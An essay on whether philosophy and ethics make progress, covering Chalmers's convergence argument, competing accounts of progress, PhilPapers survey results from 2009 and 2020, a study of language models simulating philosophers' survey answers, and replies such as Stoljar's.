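# Whether philosophy and moral inquiry make progress, and whether they can be sped up

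## What counts as progress in philosophy and ethics

Philosophy studies very general questions about knowledge, reality, mind and value, mostly by argument rather than experiment. Many of these questions are ancient, and professional philosophers still disagree about the answers. Ethics is the branch that deals with how people ought to live and act. It also has a practical side, because societies change their moral rules and we can ask whether a given change was for the better. Progress in either case means improvement over time, so anyone who asserts or denies it needs a standard of improvement, and several are in use.

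The problem of free will shows how much turns on the choice. Suppose determinism is true, so that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything a person does. Compatibilists hold that the person may still act freely. Incompatibilists deny it, and then divide over whether anyone is free in fact. If progress means agreement on the truth, there has not been much: compatibilism, the leading view, had the support of 59 percent of respondents in a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, according to David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*

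If progress means discarding bad versions of a view, the record is better. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that a hidden controller would have forced him to do it had he hesitated. The man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Some incompatibilists responded by dropping the claim that freedom requires alternatives. They kept a more careful version of their view that determinism rules out freedom, arguing that a free act must have its source in the agent and that determinism makes this impossible. Frankfurt's case also raised the new question of what it takes to be the source of an act, and it clarified the options by separating responsibility from the ability to do otherwise. Practical use would be a further kind of progress, for instance if the distinction helped a court decide when compulsion excuses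 a defendant.

Chalmers counts all of these as progress, though he gives some priority to finding the truth. He distinguishes the questions of whether philosophy makes progress, whether it makes as much as science, and why it does not make more. He answers that it obviously makes some, that it makes less than the hard sciences, and that the explanation is still incomplete, although part of it is that opponents can easily reject a premise. Separating these questions prevents many false disagreements, since an optimist who lists philosophy's achievements is not contradicting a pessimist who finds them small compared with those of physics.

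### Agreement and truth

To compare philosophy with science, Chalmers measures collective convergence, which is how much a community's agreement on an answer increases over a period. He applies this measure to a field's big questions, meaning those its members considered central at the start of the period. Today's big questions would make a poor test, because disagreement is part of the reason they are still considered big.

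To measure the degree of agreement, he suggests a statistic like Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between pairs of people and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. As a simplified illustration, suppose a question has two answers and chance is a coin toss, so that D<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. In a large group with a 60–40 split, 48 percent of pairs disagree, so the score is 1 − 0.48/0.5, or 0.04, barely above the 0 that chance would produce. A 90–10 split scores 0.64, and unanimity scores 1.

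Philosophers can also converge on a mistake. Chalmers thinks that they have moved towards atheism over the past two centuries, which atheists will see as movement towards the truth and theists as movement away from it. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 to examine the separate question of whether agreement is evidence of truth. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, that figure falls to about 2 percent.

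Smith accepts that philosophers are independent enough, since they seldom adopt a view merely because a colleague holds it, but doubts that they are reliable enough. People tend to gather and judge evidence in ways that favor what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later work found no sign that intelligence protects against this tendency. Smith concludes that on many philosophical questions there is no good reason to think philosophers are more likely to be right than wrong, and hence no good reason to treat their agreement as a sign of truth.

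That is a large step to take from such evidence. The death penalty experiment did not test philosophers on philosophy, and a bias towards prior opinions does not by itself make people unreliable, since it also leads them to keep opinions that are correct. But the argument does mean that anyone who treats consensus as success needs an independent reason to think that the process behind it tracks the truth.

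A field can also get closer to the truth while its members agree less. In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton imagine a field whose members all accept a poor theory until half of them move to a better one. If the old theory scores 0.4 for closeness to the truth and the new one 0.7, the members' average score rises from 0.4 to 0.55, but a survey of their opinions would show only that a unanimous field had split evenly.

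### What progress consists in

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what scientific progress is, and *Thinking about Progress*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, applies four of their accounts to philosophy. A convenient test case for these accounts is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, to which Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a simpler case of the same kind, a person reads the time from a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. The person's belief is true and they have good reason for it, but few would call it knowledge.

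One account identifies progress with truthlikeness, or closeness to the whole truth about a subject. Truthlikeness depends on how informative a claim is as well as how accurate it is. "The Earth is a sphere" is slightly false, but it is much more informative than the true claim "the Earth is not flat". By this standard, the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, though false, was an advance on the idea that knowledge is just true belief. A repaired version that excludes lucky guesses would be a further advance.

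Another account, going back to Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, holds that a field progresses by reducing the number and importance of its unsolved problems. What counts as a problem or a solution depends on the research tradition, so a field can advance by dropping a question as well as by answering it. Newton's followers made progress in this sense when they stopped worrying about how gravity acts across empty space. The account does not fit philosophy well because philosophers share few standards for what counts as a solution. If each applies their own, those with lenient standards will see a great deal of progress in the same history where stricter philosophers see almost none.

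Alexander Bird's account of progress requires knowledge, so a true theory that philosophers accept without adequate justification does not count as progress until they have the justification. Disagreement undermines claims of progress more on this account than on the others, because learning that equally competent colleagues reject a view seems to weaken one's justification for it.

The remaining account explains progress in terms of understanding. *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, by Dellsén, Firing and colleagues, gives the most detailed version for philosophy. Understanding something, in their sense, means having an accurate and comprehensive picture of what it depends on and what depends on it. On this account, philosophy makes progress on a subject to the extent that its research puts people in a position to understand that subject better, usually by making ideas public. Gettier made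 progress by showing that knowledge depends on something besides truth, belief and justification, although a full account of what it depends on would have been greater progress.

A case they take from Bird shows why the phrase "in a position to" matters. A scientist publishes a discovery in a minor journal and dies, and everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it. Years later another researcher finds the paper and builds on it. If progress depended on what is in people's heads, the field would have advanced, slipped back and advanced again, which seems wrong. Progress depended instead on the result remaining available. So a discipline provides progress for the public as well as for its own members.

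The authors also distinguish what constitutes progress from what promotes it. Better funding, a new method or a well-chosen question may lead to greater understanding later without being progress now. The distinction lets them credit many kinds of philosophical work while keeping a single measure of progress.

This measure is hard to apply. To know whether a book on free will has put its readers in a better position, one has to know whether it is right about what free will depends on, which is the very thing philosophers dispute. Dellsén and colleagues accept that it may be hard to tell whether a given episode was progressive. They also concede that when experts divide evenly, an outsider who cannot judge between them has gained little. Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, avoids some of this difficulty by taking the goal of philosophy to be an understanding of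 philosophical problems. On this view, someone who can explain why free will is puzzling and what each solution would make us give up has gained the main thing philosophy offers, whichever solution is right. But this is a more modest goal than finding out whether we are free, which is what many people want from philosophy.

### Moral progress in belief and in conduct

Lumer defines moral progress, in its broad sense, as a development towards a morally better state. This differs from progress in moral philosophy. An ethicist can publish a better theory of justice that changes nobody's behavior, and a government can end a cruel practice for reasons that no philosopher supplied.

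Michele Moody-Adams makes a related distinction between moral progress in belief, which deepens people's grasp of moral concepts they already have, and moral progress in practice, which puts that deeper understanding into effect. This suggests that insight comes before reform, but *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, disputes this. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann argues that in the abolition of slavery, the usual example, changes in belief and institutions were deeply intertwined, and that economic and social conditions affected what people could see as wrong. Even if each kind of change can cause the other, the distinction is useful because they call for different evidence. An opinion poll can show that people have come to condemn a practice even while they continue it, and a legal ban doesn't show either that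 they condemn it or that they have stopped.

Another question is what makes the later state better. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer lists some proposed answers: a widening circle of beings whose interests count, gains in well-being, and release from harmful or unnecessary norms. These can conflict. A reform that protects animals widens the circle but may leave some farmers worse off.

The underlying dispute is about whether there are moral facts at all. *Moral Realism* (Sayre-McCord 2026) defines moral realists as those who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. For a realist, progress in moral belief resembles progress in geography. On this view, people who came to see slavery as wrong corrected an error, and conduct improves as it comes closer to what the facts require. The difficulty is that people can compare a moral belief with the facts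 only by relying on other moral beliefs.

An anti-realist needs another standard, and Philip Kitcher has developed one of the fullest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes his view that early humans lived in small groups whose survival depended on cooperation, which broke down when members ignored one another's interests. On this view, rules arose to prevent such failures, and moral progress consists in making the rules, and the institutions that enforce and pass them on, better at preventing them. This standard does not refer to objective values, but a realist will point to a gap in it. A group might cooperate very well by exploiting outsiders, and anyone who calls that a failure must explain why the outsiders' interests belong among the problems to solve. An anti-realist can answer from their own commitments, but someone with other commitments may then measure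 progress differently.

### Reflective equilibrium

Realists and anti-realists can reason about ethics in much the same way. Both can adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. This method is usually called reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls.

Suppose someone accepts the principle that one should always do whatever saves the most lives, but also judges that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones. These conflict, so she might amend the principle to forbid killing one person as a means of saving others. She might then try it on a new case, a runaway trolley that she could steer away from five people and towards one. The amended principle allows her to steer because the death would be a side effect, and this agrees with her judgment. Sometimes she might revise the judgment instead. If she feels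 that a child drowning nearby matters more than a child starving abroad, but can find no principle she accepts that would justify the difference, she may decide that the feeling was a prejudice.

Two people who reason carefully from different starting judgments may reach different conclusions. Helen Beebee, following David Lewis, bases her account of philosophical progress on this possibility. In her view, philosophers make progress by finding out which combinations of views can withstand examination, and they need not rank those combinations. Dellsén and colleagues object that a theory of justice could fit well with its author's other opinions and still be badly wrong. The objection has most force for realists, who can treat coherence only as evidence that a view is true. Some anti-realists would reply that, at least in ethics, a coherent view cannot be wrong in any further way.

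### Amount, speed and response to effort

Even with a standard for progress, people often confuse how much a field has achieved, how fast it is advancing and how much its speed depends on effort. Chalmers compares what philosophy and science have achieved over a century or two. That doesn't show how fast either is advancing now, since a field that has achieved a lot may have stalled, and one that has achieved little may have just found a good method.

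How much progress responds to effort is harder to observe. Suppose a hundred researchers produce ten worthwhile results a year, and output rises to twelve when another hundred join them. The gain might be that small because the newcomers repeat existing work, or because everyone is waiting for an idea that nobody has had. If output had risen to twenty, a funder would have far more reason to pay for a third hundred, although the field's past achievements would be the same. The effect of effort on moral change is also hard to isolate. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) says one reason to identify past moral improvements is that people can then ask how to accelerate others, but a reform that followed a campaign may owe more to a change in the economy than to the campaigners.

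The speed of philosophical progress matters now because decisions about advanced AI may depend on open questions, such as which beings have moral claims and whose values a system should follow. The people who build and regulate these systems will have to make those decisions even if philosophers have not answered the questions. If more effort would speed up progress, there is a case for making that effort early. Otherwise, the decisions will have to allow for a good deal of ignorance.

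## Surveys of what professional philosophers believe

Two large surveys help show how far philosophers agree. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report on the PhilPapers Survey, which they ran in late 2009 and named after an online index of philosophical research. They invited the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, and 931 (47 percent) completed it. The survey had 30 short questions, such as "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or give another reply, such as "undecided" or "the question is too unclear".

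Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger survey, with 100 questions, in October and November 2020 and reported the results in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They invited 7,685 people, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. The target group included many departments that their 2009 survey had left out, as well as philosophers in other countries who publish in English. Everyone answered 40 main questions, including the 30 from 2009, and at least 10 of the other 60, assigned at random.

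### The degree of agreement

One simple measure of agreement is the chance that two respondents picked at random gave the same answer. This equals the sum of the squares of each answer's share. On free will, 59.2 percent of the 2020 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism and 18.8 percent towards libertarianism, the view that we are free and determinism is false. Another 11.2 percent thought there is no free will, and 11.4 percent gave some other reply. The chance of a match is 0.592² + 0.188² + 0.112² + 0.114², or about 0.41. For the external world it is about 0.65, because nearly 80 percent hold that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it.

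In the table below, scientific realists think, roughly, that well-supported theories are true even of things nobody can observe. Physicalists think that the mind is wholly physical. In normative ethics, consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. One-boxers take only the closed box, while two-boxers take both because nothing they do now can change what is inside.

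| Question (2020) | Answers, percent | Chance that two respondents match |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | permissible 81.7, impermissible 13.1, other 5.4 | 0.69 |
| External world | non-skeptical realism 79.5, idealism 6.6, skepticism 5.4, other 9.8 | 0.65 |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75.1, permissible 17.7, other 7.1 | 0.60 |
| Science | realism 72.4, anti-realism 15.0, other 12.8 | 0.56 |
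| God | atheism 66.9, theism 18.9, other 14.0 | 0.50 |
| Meta-ethics | moral realism 62.1, anti-realism 26.1, other 11.8 | 0.47 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59.2, libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2, other 11.4 | 0.41 |
| Mind | physicalism 51.9, non-physicalism 32.1, other 15.9 | 0.40 |
| Is there philosophical progress? | a little 46.6, a lot 41.7, none 3.8, other 8.4 | 0.40 |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes 39.0, one box 31.2, other 30.2 | 0.34 |
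| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 25.0, consequentialism 21.4, deontology 19.7, several or other 33.9 | 0.26 |

These shares leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse several answers. So many did this in normative ethics that each theory's share in the table includes only the people who chose that theory alone.

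If respondents were spread evenly over three answers, two chosen at random would still agree a third of the time, so the 0.34 for Newcomb's problem is about as low as the score can be. With four answers the minimum is 0.25, and normative ethics is just above that. Chalmers's correction for chance, with an even spread as the baseline, gives 0.53 for the external world, 0.22 for free will and 0.01 for Newcomb's problem. Even these figures slightly overstate agreement, because they count "other" as a single answer, although one person in that group may be undecided while another rejects the question.

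Philosophers also differ in how firmly they hold the leading view. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers found that 62 percent accepted atheism outright and 11 percent leaned towards it. For compatibilism, the figures were 35 and 24 percent.

Philosophers mostly agree about abortion and capital punishment, despite their low agreement on normative ethics, the general question of what makes acts right. They may reach the same conclusions from different theories, or they may share a moral and political outlook that owes little to theory. The agreement about abortion also partly follows from agreement about God, since the correlation between theism and thinking abortion permissible was −0.65. Philosophers are much more divided on other practical questions. On food, 48.0 percent thought it ordinarily permissible to eat meat, 26.5 percent would allow only animal products such as milk and eggs, and 18.4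 percent would allow neither.

One survey question asked which beings are conscious, which bears on how people should treat animals and AI systems. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought at least some fish are conscious, and about a third thought the same of flies. Only 3.4 percent thought any AI system that existed in 2020 was conscious. For future AI systems, 39.2 percent thought some would be conscious, 26.8 percent rejected the idea, and the remaining third were uncommitted.

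Asked how much philosophical progress there is, almost no respondents chose "none", and the rest divided fairly evenly between "a little" and "a lot". They were more confident about philosophical knowledge, with 56.2 percent saying that there is a lot of it, 32.5 percent a little and 3.6 percent none. These answers are compatible, since philosophers could know a lot without having learned most of it recently. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 12.2 percent of specialists in metaphilosophy, the study of the nature of philosophy, said that there is no philosophical knowledge, compared with 3.5 percent of other philosophers.

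### Changes between 2009 and 2020

Between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for virtue ethics stayed at 18.2 percent among comparable philosophers, and support for theism fell to 12.5 percent. The headline figures instead show virtue ethics rising from 18.2 to 37.0 percent and theism from 14.6 to 18.9 percent. They are misleading because the 2020 survey reached many more departments and made it easier to endorse several answers. The 2009 percentages also include people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, under "other", while the 2020 percentages leave them out.

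To make the comparison fair, the organizers selected 100 departments in 2020 that resembled the original 99, counted people toward a view only if they endorsed no other, and treated skipped questions the same way in both years. On its results site, PhilPapers also compares the people who answered both times. Its preferred measure is the swing, which is the change between the two years in the gap between a view's share and the average share of all the named answers to that question.

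In logic, for example, support for the classical view fell from 51.6 percent in 2009 to 39.8 percent in 2020. Support for non-classical logic, which gives up some standard rule such as the rule that every statement is either true or false, rose from 15.4 to 17.0 percent. The non-classical share went from 18.1 points below the average of the two to 11.4 points below, a swing of 6.7 points, even though the share itself grew by only 1.6 points. Most of the support that classical logic lost went to "other", and some of that shift may be due to the new options for combining answers.

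| View | 2009, percent | 2020, percent | Swing, comparable departments | Swing, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard for "knowing" is the same in every context (invariantism) | 31.1 | 21.0 | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | 15.4 | 17.0 | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| The standard for "knowing" varies with context (contextualism) | 40.1 | 42.4 | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| A person can judge an act right without any motive to do it | 29.8 | 33.2 | +4.4 | 0 |
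| Some knowledge does not rest on experience | 71.1 | 74.8 | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| Laws of nature are only regularities | 24.7 | 24.4 | +4.3 | +1.9 |
| Compatibilism | 59.1 | 62.8 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| One should not switch the trolley | 7.6 | 11.9 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Atheism | 72.8 | 74.2 | +1.8 | −1.0 |

Professional philosophers are not moving steadily towards consensus. Of the 29 questions with published figures for both survey years, opinion moved towards the most popular answer of 2009 on 13 and away from it on 16. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer rose from 0.41 to 0.44 for free will, but fell from 0.42 to 0.37 for the laws of nature.

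Most of the changes are also too small to be strong evidence that philosophers' views shifted. In the comparable departments, 27 percent of those invited completed the 2020 survey, compared with 47 percent in 2009, so a change of a few points may reflect who replied. Even if both sets of replies were random samples, a share near 60 percent could easily move by about four points by chance, and compatibilism gained less than that.

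Among the people who answered both surveys, most swings were below 2 points, which the organizers take to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. But a swing is a net figure, so a small one can hide many individual changes. If 50 people gave up moral realism and 50 others adopted it, the swing would be zero although 100 people had changed their minds.

New faculty account for some of the movement in departments. Atheism and the belief that some knowledge does not rest on experience both gained support in the departments but lost it among people who answered the survey twice. The organizers removed these repeat respondents from the departmental figures and compared the two groups. Younger philosophers also favored many of the views that did better in the departments than among repeat respondents. The organizers conclude that newcomers explain much of the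 difference, but not all of it.

Differences by age may indicate what later surveys will find. The strongest was that younger philosophers were more likely to think it wrong to eat animals and animal products, with a correlation of 0.27 between that view and year of birth. If they keep this view as they age, the profession will move towards veganism as older members retire. But a single survey cannot show whether the difference between generations will last or whether people tend to drop the view later in life.

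### Specialists and non-specialists

If studying a question closely makes philosophers more reliable, specialists should be better guides than their colleagues, and one might expect them to agree with each other more. Bourget and Chalmers found that the share of specialists choosing a given answer in 2009 differed from the share of non-specialists by 9.3 percentage points on average, excluding "other" replies.

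In the 2020 survey, specialists are more united than other philosophers on some questions and less united on others. Decision theorists agree much more about Newcomb's problem, which belongs to their field, with 23 percent of them taking one box, against 46 percent of non-specialists. Logicians are close to evenly split on classical logic, which non-specialists favor by 73 percent to 27. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, divide equally over contextualism, a view of knowledge that 71 percent of their colleagues accept and that the profession as a whole has been moving towards.

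Epistemologists are not unanimous about a famous refutation in their own field either. More than half a century after Gettier published his counterexamples, 20 percent of the epistemologists who gave a definite answer still accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, compared with 30 percent of non-specialists.

The largest gap by far is in the philosophy of religion, where 78 percent of specialists are theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Expertise might lead people to theism, but religious belief is at least as likely to lead people to specialize in religion. The survey recorded opinions and specialties at the same time, so it can't show which came first. If the specialists chose the field because they already believed, their theism is weak evidence that God exists.

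### How well philosophers know one another's views

Philosophers do not judge very accurately how much they disagree. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also ran a Metasurvey, in which 216 members of the target group predicted how their colleagues would answer. Excluding "other" replies, the average prediction was off by about 15 percentage points, which on a question with two answers is the difference between an even split and a 65–35 majority.

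Respondents as a group mostly erred by underestimating support for the majority view, which they did on 19 of the 30 questions. On average they expected 67 percent support for scientific realism when the true figure was 87, and 53 percent for moral realism when it was 67. They expected an even split on whether some statements are true purely because of what they mean, as "all bachelors are unmarried" seems to be, but 71 percent of their colleagues accepted that some are. On four questions they were wrong about which view was most popular.

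Such mistakes can affect research. Bourget and Chalmers imagine a philosopher who thinks this distinction is sound and would strengthen her article, but leaves it out because she believes most of her colleagues reject it. This makes the article worse by her own standards and gives readers one more sign that the distinction is unpopular. The Metasurvey is a reason to distrust casual claims, including those by philosophers, that nobody in philosophy agrees about anything. PhilPapers decided against repeating the Metasurvey in 2020 because the results of the first survey were by then well known.

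### Limits of the surveys

Three-quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not complete the survey. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as high among respondents as among those invited, and the share of women was about three-quarters as high. When the organizers reweighted the answers by gender and specialty, most results changed by less than 3 points. The share of all respondents who see a lot of progress in philosophy fell more, from 41.5 to 38.3 percent. Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. If philosophers who think the big questions are confused tend to ignore surveys about them, the figures will overstate support for the standard answers.

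Both surveys mainly describe the analytic tradition, which is dominant in the English-speaking world. Four-fifths of the 2020 respondents identified as analytic philosophers, and more than half worked in the United States. The organizers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that were both familiar to enough respondents and suited to multiple choice. Agreement within this group may come from a shared education, and a survey of philosophers worldwide might find less agreement.

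The short labels also conceal differences, since two people who both choose "moral realism" may disagree about what moral facts are. In 2009, 39 percent of the relevant specialists refused to choose between empiricism and rationalism, broadly the views that knowledge comes from experience and that it comes from reason. Question order sometimes affected the answers. Among respondents with a definite view, either 89 or 78 percent would switch the trolley, depending on whether they had already considered a case of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people. Effects this large seem unusual, since there was no significant effect in 18 other comparisons that the organizers had planned in advance, after correction for the number of tests.

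The surveys' main limitation as a measure of progress is that the organizers chose issues philosophers were still debating, so the low scores are weak evidence of how much philosophers have settled. Chalmers avoids this problem by starting from the big questions of the past. The best remedy is to keep asking the same questions, as the 2020 survey did, but eleven years is a short time in a field where most people keep their views and hold their posts for decades. Working out what the remaining disagreement implies about progress takes argument as well as survey data.

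### Simulating the respondents

Surveys of this size are slow and depend on volunteers, so some researchers have tried using language models to answer in people's place. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested whether this works for philosophers. Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers and gave seven models each person's university, doctorate, specialties and interests. Each model answered the 100 questions of the 2020 survey as that person. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller ones.

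The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another much less than the real ones. On a scale from 0 (rejection) to 1 (acceptance), the variance in answers to a question averaged 0.062 for the humans and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the human spread, but on ten questions all its simulated philosophers gave the same answer.

The models' answers were also heavily stereotyped. Specializing in the philosophy of religion correlated with theism at 0.40 in the 2020 survey and at 0.88 in GPT-5.1's answers. The same model almost always assigned philosophers of biology the view that a person's identity over time is a biological matter (a correlation of 0.93), although the survey found no significant difference between these specialists and other philosophers. After Shi and Haupt trained one of the smaller models on answers from the 2009 survey, the overall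 strength of the correlations between its answers was closer to the human pattern, but the answers became less varied.

Part of this result comes from the study's design, which had the models give their most probable answer every time. If 60 percent of philosophers with a certain profile are compatibilists, a model that has estimated the proportions perfectly will still answer "compatibilism" for all of them. Shi and Haupt leave tests of more varied sampling to later work. The human data are also limited, because the 277 philosophers had answered only 19 percent of the questions, and some of the specialties compared had fewer than five members. The exaggerated stereotypes are harder to explain away where they can be checked against the much larger 2020 survey. For now, researchers still need to survey philosophers to learn how they divide on a question.

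## The argument from persistent disagreement, and the replies

Surveys can show how much philosophers disagree, but getting from disagreement to a lack of progress takes a further argument. Chalmers gives the best-known version in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*:

1. Empirical premise: Philosophers have not converged to a large extent on answers to their big questions.
2. Bridging premise: If they have not converged to a large extent on answers to these questions, they have not converged to a large extent on the true answers.
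3. Conclusion: Philosophers have not converged to a large extent on the truth about their big questions.

"Large" here means as large as the convergence in the hard sciences over the same period. Chalmers counts mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology as hard sciences, but not the social sciences, where researchers have arguably converged less. He therefore concludes only that philosophy has converged less than the hard sciences, which leaves room for some convergence. If philosophers have been moving towards the truth, he suggests, 10 to 20 percent more of them may have had true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809 about the big questions of 1809.

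Because the bridging premise compares philosophy with science, it could be false, even though it looks like a truism. Suppose agreement among scientists had risen greatly, always in favor of false theories, while agreement among philosophers had risen slightly, in favor of true ones. Philosophers would then have converged less than scientists overall but more on the truth. So the premise depends on scientists' agreement being at least as likely to be correct as philosophers' agreement. One might doubt this because so many scientific theories have turned out to be false. Chalmers answers by asking about broad options instead of exact theories. Newton's laws are not quite right, but the astronomers who came to agree that the Earth goes around the sun were right.

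### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

The ideal evidence for the empirical premise would be surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909, but nobody carried them out, so Chalmers compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems for the coming century. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. The other list comes from Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and includes whether matter exists and what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. Philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and have come close on almost none.

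The comparison is unfair to philosophy in some ways. Hilbert wrote for researchers and wanted problems that were difficult but within reach, while Russell wrote an introduction for the general reader, and several of his problems were already ancient. A philosopher who had listed 23 precise research problems in 1912 would probably have a better record today. One of them might have been whether the logical system that Russell was then completing with Alfred North Whitehead could prove every truth of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel settled that in 1931 by showing that no consistent system of this kind can.

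Mathematics is also an unusually demanding standard, since proof compels agreement more than any other method does. Chalmers expects similar lists for physics, chemistry and biology to show a similar pattern, but he doesn't compile them. Even mathematicians disagree when a question becomes philosophical. Hilbert's first problem is whether there is a size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute that such a size exists. Mathematicians accept this result but still disagree about whether the original question has an answer.

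A fairer list would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't refute the comparative thesis, which is about the questions a field considers central. Russell's list is a reasonable sample of those, and Chalmers accepts that philosophers can solve smaller problems. But the two lists can't be used to estimate how far philosophy is behind.

Another objection is that philosophy should get credit for the sciences that grew out of it. Chalmers avoids most of this objection by starting the comparison in 1809 or 1909, after physics had become a separate field. Psychology, linguistics and economics separated later, but he thinks they have settled only a small fraction of the questions that were central to philosophy at those dates. He also grants that philosophers have stopped discussing a few big questions because they came to agree, perhaps including whether all people are equal, but he thinks this has happened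 less often than in the hard sciences.

Daniel Stoljar, the best-known optimist about philosophical progress, thinks it has happened often. On the Oxford University Press blog, he distinguishes the topics of philosophy, such as mind and body, from the questions philosophers ask about them. The topics last for centuries, but the questions change as philosophers answer them, so people who notice only the topics think nothing has been settled.

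One of Stoljar's examples is a puzzle that W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. Quine held that a speaker's behavior must determine what their words mean. But if someone says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and the speaker's behavior would fit either. The puzzle is how words can then have definite meanings. According to Stoljar, philosophers have resolved it by agreeing that meaning depends on more than behavior. They still ask how meaning fits into the natural world, but without Quine's assumption. Another example is how one historical event can cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others answered this by developing accounts of causation that tie it less closely to laws.

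If Stoljar is right that this is the normal pattern, the empirical premise is false, and his reply answers the comparative thesis as well as the claim that philosophy makes no progress. His reply also explains why a survey of current opinion would miss the progress. But Chalmers also measures convergence on past questions. He and Stoljar differ over how finely to divide those questions. Quine's question is still open if it was how there can be meaning in a physical world, but closed if it was how to reconcile two particular claims.

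Stoljar says that philosophers have solved the mind–body problem as Descartes understood it, because Descartes falsely assumed that to be material is simply to take up space. Coliva and Doulas reply, in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, that if the assumption is philosophical, it isn't clear that all philosophers have rejected it, and that if scientists refuted it, philosophers can't claim the success. Stoljar's case is also incomplete, because a few solved problems show only that philosophers can solve some, while the comparative thesis is about the proportions solved in philosophy and in science. To test it, someone would have to take a sample of old questions from each field, divide them equally finely, and compare the proportions answered in each field.

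### Why philosophical arguments seldom settle anything

Chalmers's immediate explanation for the lack of convergence is that philosophers have very few decisive arguments, meaning arguments whose premises and steps nearly everyone in the field accepts. Mathematicians start from axioms and experimenters from observations, and rejecting either means giving up a great deal. But a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to reject without giving up much. Philosophers are familiar with this premise deniability because they and their opponents both use it.

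An argument about zombies, which Chalmers himself has defended, is a good example. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no conscious experience. It talks about pain and pulls its hand away from a flame, but it feels nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of them without contradiction, they are possible.
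3. If they are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

Some physicalists reject the first premise. In their view, a full description of how a creature perceives, remembers and reports on its own states already includes consciousness, so people who think they are imagining a zombie have left something out. But this view denies that there is a further question about what the creature feels, and to many people it seems obvious that there is one.

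Other physicalists accept the first premise and reject the second. They point out that we seem able to conceive of water that is not H<sub>2</sub>O, although water is H<sub>2</sub>O and could not have been anything else. Defenders of the argument answer that we are conceiving of some other liquid that looks and tastes like water, which really is possible. They add that this explanation won't work for pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain. The physicalists reply that we think about our own experiences using special concepts, which would make zombies seem possible even if consciousness were physical.

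Neither side has to say anything absurd, and philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey, 16 percent thought zombies inconceivable, 36 percent thought them conceivable but impossible, 23 percent thought them possible, and the rest gave some other reply. Still, each camp has learned from the exchange what it must accept to keep its position. Chalmers thinks this is typical. Philosophers discard crude versions of a view and develop better ones, but general positions such as physicalism rarely disappear.

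Having several arguments for the same conclusion seldom helps settle a disagreement, because someone who can easily reject each of them can usually reject them all. Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that almost everyone in the field accepts. Most suggestions, such as Gettier's argument about knowledge, were arguments against a fairly specific view. The few with positive conclusions either didn't answer a big question or lacked near-universal acceptance.

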